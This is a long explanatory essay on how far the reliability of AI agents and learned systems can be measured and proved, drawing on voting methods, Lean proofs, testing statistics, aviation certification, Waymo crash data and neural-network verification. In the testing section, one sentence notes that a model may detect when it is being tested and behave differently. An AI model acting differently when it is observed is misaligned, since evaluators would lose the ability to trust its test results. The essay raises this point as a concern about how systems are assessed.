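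A model with a 16-hour horizon has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that long, so a company can't count on it to work alone for two working days. If its risk of failure per minute is constant, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. With a Weibull curve of the shape Hamilton found typical, the limit is under a minute. The type of curve METR uses gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull does, and Ord points out that we can't tell from the data which is right. Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure horizons even at 95 per cent success. So nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete at the success rates that much useful work requires.

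### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried to stop errors from accumulating by correcting them at every step, as von Neumann had proposed for circuits. They tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models in 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which requires at most 63 moves, but almost never with many more disks. A few lines of ordinary code solve it perfectly, so the experiment was useful only as a test of the method.

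Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program then put that position into the next call. *LEAD* (2026) explains that discarding the history keeps mistakes in earlier text from misleading the model.

The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones, and its mirror image contains k more wrong than right, so their probabilities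 are in the ratio pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of accepting the right answer is therefore

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A perfect run needs the right answer at all 1,048,575 steps. The table shows what happens if p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
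| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. That is why the method can reach a million steps with a modest number of votes per step. In von Neumann's circuits, the components that counted the votes could also err, which lowered the error rate the circuits could tolerate. Here an ordinary program counts the votes and almost never miscounts, so voting works as long as the model is right more than half the time.

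Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives about a 99.9 per cent chance of a perfect run with a lead of three votes (k = 3). They ran the whole puzzle with that setting, and every move was right.

### What it cost

Three votes per move required more than three million calls to the model. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows as s ln s, where s is the number of steps, so a puzzle with a thousand times as many moves would cost about 1,500 times as much. The calls for one move can run at the same time, so voting adds much less to the waiting time than to the cost.

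Meyerson and colleagues deliberately chose the small model, which they estimated saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more overall even if it had never made a mistake, because the puzzle requires at least one call per move.

Splitting the task finely also saves money. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, hardly any two answers would match, and the program would need a huge number of calls to find a winner. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one move at a time.

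### Discarding suspect answers

Voting assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But at one mistake in a thousand, each test would contain only about ten mistakes. Even if one in twenty of those recurred in the other test, the two tests could easily have had no mistakes in common.

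The full run did reveal shared mistakes. If mistakes were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. They were both wrong far more often when the program accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about one time in ten, and bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. The program therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked again. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which both votes were wrong.

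Some moves remained unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting favours the more common answer, so a single step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way can ruin a run, however many votes the program collects. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer to one step 60 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise. With k = 3, the right answer wins that step only 23 per cent of the time, and with k = 4 only 16 per cent.

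Using several models or rewording the question might help, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, though separate models also share many mistakes.

### Where the method stops working

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide what the steps were. The positions of the 20 disks also contain all the information needed for the next call. By contrast, an agent repairing a large program may not discover until the fiftieth step that the first was a mistake, and a short summary of its progress may omit the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

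The program also has to detect when two answers are the same. This is easy when an answer is a disk and two peg numbers, but harder when it is code. Two competent engineers might fix the same bug with different code, and the program would count their fixes as different answers even though both work. A second language model could check whether answers are equivalent, but it would also make mistakes.

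Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models choose the steps. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some model calls proposed ways to split the problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. The results were promising, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to divide the work, unlike deciding how to investigate a fall in a company's sales.

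### Answers a program can check

Majority voting is unnecessary if a trustworthy program can check whether an answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem on only 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A vote could easily choose a common wrong answer. With a checker, one correct attempt is enough, and the chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. If every attempt is wrong, the checker rejects them all. This failure is safe because the user knows there is no answer yet, whereas a vote would have produced a wrong answer that looked right.

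Mathematical proofs allow this kind of checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, a model can make thousands of faulty attempts without compromising the final proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes agents that used this method to solve some open problems, including ones posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

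On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. For the rest, readers had to check the written argument themselves, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these results might contain errors.

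The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but the true share with errors could be much higher because experts had barely started reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those without a Lean version, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's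 *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Checking by hand becomes harder as proofs get longer. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, and asked five physicists to decide what to do with it. If each page had a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal mistake, the whole proof would have a 32 per cent chance of being sound.

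Lean checks the statement typed into it, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who relies on a Lean proof can skip its thousands of intermediate steps, but still has to check that the definitions and final statement describe the intended problem.

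## How much reliability can testing prove?

Most AI outputs have no equivalent of Lean to check them, so developers mainly run a system on test cases and count the failures. If a system passes every test, its failure rate is probably low, but how low depends on how many tests it passed.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean record had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

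(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If a system passes all 300 trials, its failure rate is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95 per cent of such test programmes. Showing a failure rate below one in a million at the same confidence takes three million trials without a failure. One failure during the tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

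Testing is manageable for modest reliability claims. To show that its chatbot quotes a wrong price less than once in a thousand conversations, a shop needs 3,000 test conversations without a wrong price. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even a test of this size is demanding to do properly. Testers have to choose cases at random from the conditions the system will meet in use and recognise every failure. If they notice only one failure in ten, n tests with no noticed failures limit the rate of noticed failures to 3/n, but the rate of all failures only to 30/n. The system must also behave in use as it did in the test, which is doubtful for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

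### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to flight software. Their example was a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, a limit ten times stricter than the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated how long, on average, testers would wait to see one failure.

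| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

At the FAA's limit, one copy of a system would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, before failing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets that limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. The program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the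 experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test, because testers can run through years of use quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second and already use most of their computer's speed.

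Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a system should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

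They also showed that debugging brings diminishing returns, because testing leaves the rare faults behind, as Gray had argued about Tandem's software. In the testing of one command and control system, increasing the running time nearly twelvefold cut the failure rate by a factor of less than four. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing would miss most of these faults, but users running 5,000 copies would together encounter each one about once a year.

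### How aviation gets round the problem

Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because development assurance, which includes checking the requirements and the design, also gives engineers confidence that few or no dangerous faults remain. This evidence has limits too. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceded that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

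Failure-free testing supports a stronger reliability claim when design analysis has already given engineers confidence in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure.

The method is conservative because it assumes the worst about the other 5 per cent. A system with a very high failure rate would probably fail the test, and one with a very low rate would probably survive the next 10n hours too. The worst case is in between, at roughly one failure every 4n hours. A system with that failure rate would pass the test 78 per cent of the time, so a clean test lowers the chance that the system is faulty only from 5 per cent to about 4. If it is faulty, it has a 92 per cent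 chance of failing within the next 10n hours. The overall chance of a failure in that time is therefore at most 3.6 per cent. For an observer with no prior confidence, the formula in the previous section gives 91 per cent.

Most of the assurance in this example comes from the 95 per cent, since the chance of failure could not have exceeded 5 per cent even without a test. The engineers therefore need better grounds for that figure than a company's past success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Design analysis can also be wrong, as Boeing's was for MCAS.

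### Expanding use in stages

When a new aircraft enters service, it needs only enough evidence to support its fleet's early flights, not the fleet's whole lifetime. Suppose the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, about as much as 30 aircraft flying ten hours a day. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support that year. If the year passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours can support up to a million more, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. It assumes that the future will resemble the past, so engineers have to reconsider the evidence whenever the software, the environment or the security threats change.

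Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when engineers start with justified confidence in the design, but points out that early users bear more risk. If each stage has ten times as many hours as the one before but the same chance of a failure, passengers in the first stage face ten times the risk per hour of those in the second.

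Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the risk is unequal but consider the practice ethical, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and experience then reduces it. This defence is reasonable if the initial estimate is sound, but if the engineers were overconfident, early users face a risk that nobody has judged tolerable.

Bootstrapping also relies on a record without failures, but real fleets have faults. Airlines report incidents promptly, and the FAA can order a correction or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious about any single repair, because it can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Engineers need either a long run without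 failures or good evidence that the repair added nothing dangerous before they trust the repaired program as much as the old one.

### Why learned systems gain less from testing

Nobody can become 95 per cent confident that a learned system has no dangerous faults by reading its parameters. At 50 per cent confidence, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 10n hours would be about 40 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For a language model, even 50 per cent confidence would be hard to defend, because such models sometimes make serious mistakes. Engineers could start from a weaker belief, for example that harmful failures occur less than once in 10,000 uses, but they would need evidence for that too.

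Updates make reliability even harder to prove. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system applies only to the exact configuration tested. If the developer changes the model, the prompt, a software tool or the documents the system consults, some of the evidence may become invalid, and the developer should retest whatever the change could affect. Engineers can often work out which parts of conventional software a change could affect, but retraining can alter parameters throughout a model, so its effects are much harder to confine. A system that updates itself from experience needs this retesting each time it keeps a change.

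Many learned systems have the advantage of heavy use. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day accumulates three million trials in three days. If none of those answers caused harm, the company would have evidence, before the next update, that fewer than one in a million answers cause harm. But the company has to know which answers caused harm, and users may not notice a wrong answer or connect it with a later problem. Crashes are much easier to count, so driverless cars are a better test of how much can be learned from use.

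### What driverless cars have shown

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, US drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive just under 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five urban areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The first three columns of figures below are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo publishes. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence range for the reduction. It uses the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates,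 and treats the human figure as having no uncertainty.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last range is wider because it depends on only three crashes. Waymo confirms each crash's severity from police reports, and lists it as unknown if it can't get a report in time. A few late reports could therefore noticeably change the 95 per cent figure, but not enough to remove the difference.

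Systematic errors in the comparison matter more than chance for the other two rows. Waymo has to report even minor contacts to the US road safety regulator, while many human drivers never report theirs. Waymo therefore leaves out crashes that caused damage but no injuries, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. This adjustment is uncertain because under-reporting varies from place to place. Without it, Waymo's cars still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

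Waymo also adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. Its cars had between 65 per cent (Los Angeles) and 90 per cent (San Francisco) fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so even a perfect driver would still be in some.

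Waymo calculated these figures itself, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, gives them some independent support. The study covered 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer, close to Waymo's own figure, but that the overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than for humans. The study does not verify Waymo's latest figures, because it covers less than a fifth of the miles they are based on.

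The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The cars use roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo cautions that it rarely snows in these cities and that the comparison does not account for every difference, such as time of day, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Some critics object to comparing the cars with average human drivers, who include distracted people in old cars. People driving new cars with automatic emergency braking might be a fairer comparison for judging the driving software. The average driver is a reasonable comparison for a passenger or pedestrian who wants to know whether these cars make the streets safer.

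Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports that the IIHS president, David Harkey, thinks current data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion. Koopman warns that summary dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

### What the miles cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over the same distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5 per cent chance of having none. So even a record with no fatal crashes would only just show that Waymo's cars kill no more often than average drivers. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways.

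Showing that self-driving cars have fatal crashes a tenth as often as human drivers would take about three billion miles without a fatal crash. Waymo added 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that pace it would need nearly 14 more years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal crash.

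The large fall in serious injuries is good evidence that deaths have fallen too, since violent collisions cause both. It is weaker evidence about the risk from a rare software fault that might kill people without first causing many lesser crashes, for example by making every car misread the same temporary road layout.

No single version of Waymo's software drove all these miles, which go back to 2019. If only the latest 50 million counted as evidence about the current version, a record with no fatal crashes would show only that its fatal crash rate was likely to be below 60 per billion miles, which is several times the human average. The older miles are still relevant, though, because the results have been steady as the software changed. In Waymo's analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and 82 per cent fewer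 with cyclists. The latest figures, which include those miles, are 93 and 86 per cent. This suggests that updates have on the whole preserved the cars' safety, though the next one might not.

### Five runs of the same task

AI agents have no comparable public record of use, so researchers have to measure their reliability in experiments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the other, τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The paper used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

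Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Repeated runs can show differences that a single accuracy score hides. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 per cent of runs. The first always fails on the same fifth of tasks, so its owner can identify those tasks and give them to a person. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, so it succeeds in all five runs on only about a third of them, and nobody can tell in advance which run will fail.

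Rabanser and colleagues measured this consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging the results. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

They also repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with tools that had a 20 per cent chance of failing, and with changes to the data format. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

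| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Same result on repeated runs | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Coping with broken tools and changed formats | Already good in most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Very uneven, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Stated confidence matches the average success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
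| Obeying rules, such as charging the right amount | Much better in the newest models |

Accuracy rose considerably over two years, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Overall reliability was the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and stated confidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common rule violations.

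The difference between the two confidence results matters when people decide which of an agent's work to check. If an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and always reports 70 per cent confidence, its reports are accurate on average but don't show which tasks are more likely to have failed. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

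### Will more capable agents simply be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only at or near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They are answering the objection that reliability will follow from capability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Developers also keep moving on to harder tasks as models improve. Until agents are nearly perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are and how they cope with a reworded request.

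The objection still has some merit. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.04 for consistency over many runs, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time scores 0.81, so a large enough gain in accuracy will raise consistency too. Users also benefit from fewer failures, even if the remaining ones are unpredictable. But the results do show that two years of rising accuracy had not yet brought a comparable gain in consistency.

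The study has other limits. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have given different results. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the main source of randomness where the models allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. Developers have since released stronger models, and the scores may not apply to them.

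The rule of three also limits what five runs of each task can establish. The τ-bench tests gave each model 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks. An agent that broke no rules in any of them could still break a rule in up to 2.3 per cent of conversations, or about 23 times a day at an airline that handles 1,000 a day. The true limit is higher, because five runs of one task are less informative than single runs of five different tasks. If an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the 130 runs amount to only 26 trials, and the limit rises to about 11 per cent. An airline that wanted to show fewer than one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations would need 30,000 test conversations without one, covering the full variety of its customers' requests. It might have to repeat much of this testing whenever its supplier changed the model.

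## Can a learned system be specified and verified like flight software?

Regulators rely on development assurance where testing isn't enough. For flight software, most of the rules are in the standard DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. DO-178C assumes that people wrote the program and can explain what each part is for, which isn't true of a learned system.

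### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C has five levels of rigour, which match the severity categories in the first section. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the requirements are consistent or that the code follows the design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every decision both ways, showing that each condition in it matters |
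| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | No minimum |

Developers must also connect everything the software does to a documented requirement and show by testing that it meets each one, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. They trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This lets them find functions that are missing because a requirement has no code. They also find code that has no requirement, which engineers have to justify or remove because it may do something nobody asked for.

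A requirement might call for a warning when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The program then contains one decision with two conditions, altitude below 500 feet and gear up. Three tests are enough for Level A. The warning should sound at 400 feet with the gear up. It should not sound at 600 feet with the gear up, which shows that altitude affects the decision, or at 400 feet with the gear down, which shows that the gear does too.

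Engineers write these tests from the requirements and then measure coverage, meaning which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, the tests missed something, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Coverage can't show that the program gives the right answer for every altitude.

### Why code coverage reveals so little about a neural network

A neural network consists of many units called nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and one more parameter, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step, called ReLU, is the only decision in the program that runs the network. The program repeats the same few lines of code for every node.

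A single node could handle the altitude part of the warning. If x is the altitude in hundreds of feet, let

output = max(0, 5 − x),

and let the warning sound whenever the output is positive. A test at 300 feet takes the decision one way and a test at 800 feet takes it the other, so two tests cover all the code. Now suppose that training had produced a 4 instead of the 5. Both tests would still pass and coverage would still be complete, but pilots would get no warning between 400 and 500 feet.

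In a conventional program, a reviewer can check the number 500 in the code against the altitude in the requirement, and a tester can try altitudes just above and below it. A network with a million parameters usually has no single number that corresponds to a requirement. One input that makes some nodes positive and others zero can run every branch of the network's code, even if the parameters are random.

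In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues found that ten random inputs exercised all the code of every network they tried but activated at most about a third of the nodes. They proposed measuring the share of nodes that tests activate, which reveals more than code coverage. But a node's effect depends on which other nodes are active. A network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive nodes, and activating each node once tests very few of them.

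### Proving a program correct

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. One of the best-known successes is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and the processor. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as a mathematical specification requires, whatever requests other programs make. The core therefore never crashes or writes data past the end of a block of memory. Earlier use of the code had uncovered 16 defects, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

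The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof did not cover how long operations take, so one program might still obtain another's secret data by timing operations.

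The proof also could not show that the specification was right. For example, a proof would have confirmed that Ariane 5's two navigation units shut down as specified.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Engineers who try to specify and verify a learned system as they would flight software face two obstacles. They often have no specification to check the system against, and even when they have one, proving that the system meets it may take too much computation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus and Thales, lists specification and verification as two of seven main challenges.

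A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers. A complete specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state, for every possible combination of those numbers, whether the image shows a pedestrian. "A person on foot" is a good definition for people, but it refers to objects in the street, not pixel values. Developers instead use labelled pictures as the specification. If the pictures include no one on crutches, or include a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, the specification itself is faulty.

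Engineers can still specify some properties. A common one is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer f for an image x and for any image x′ that is almost identical:

if every pixel value in x′ is within ε of its value in x, then f(x′) = f(x).

This rules out a detector that stops detecting a pedestrian because of slight camera noise. But it does not cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that step changes many pixels by much more than ε. If the network is wrong about x, a proof of robustness shows only that it is also wrong about every image within ε of x.

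Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that nobody could yet turn written safety standards into formal specifications that software tools can check. Language models can now draft these specifications, but a person still has to confirm that they mean the same as the written standards, as with the Lean proofs described earlier.

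### Why proofs about networks take so long

Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The sum is never more than 1, because only one node can be positive at a time. A fast proof method calculates the range of each node separately. Each node can reach 1, so the method proves only that the sum is at most 2. If the specification requires the sum to stay below 1.5, the method can't prove that the network meets it, even though it does.

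Treating positive and negative values of x as separate cases gives the exact answer, because the network is a straight-line formula in each. But every node that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so verification tools use fast approximations and split the problem into as few cases as possible. α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers, though it is usually used to prove robustness around one image at a time. Large language models are far larger, and most of what they do has no specification to verify it against.

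### Collision avoidance, where the right answers are in a table

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives two reasons aircraft makers turn to machine learning. It can handle tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility, and it can do some other tasks more efficiently. Collision avoidance belongs to the second group, because engineers already have the right answers and want to use a network to store them in less memory.

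Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, but often gives unnecessary alerts. To design its successor, ACAS X, engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of states, each describing the aircraft's positions and movements. A computer then gave a score Q to every possible advisory a in every state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

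R is the immediate reward or penalty, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilots. P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the last term is the score of the best advisory in that state, so the sum averages over the possible next states. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

The scores take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center. Even a table of turning advisories with about 1/180 as many entries takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A few small neural networks can approximate the table in a few megabytes. The table then serves as a complete specification for the networks.

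In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues analysed 45 early networks, each with 300 nodes, for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. They tested ten properties. One was that a network should advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder is close and approaching from the left. For each property, their program, also called Reluplex, searched for an input that violated it. The program first ignored the ReLU rule and solved the remaining equations, which are easy, then adjusted any nodes whose values broke the rule. It split a node into two cases only if repeated adjustments failed. If it ruled out every case, the property held.

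Reluplex proved some properties, found violations of others, and ran out of time on some. This was a large advance, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The ten properties also cover only part of the table, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give the wrong advice in many other encounters. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison of tools for verifying collision-avoidance networks, which found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

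### Storing the network's mistakes

In 2021, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues used a design called a safety net, which works even if the network is imperfect. Engineers compare the network with the original table in advance and store the correct answers for inputs where the two might differ. In flight, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. A less accurate network needs more stored answers, which take up more memory, but it does not make the system less safe.

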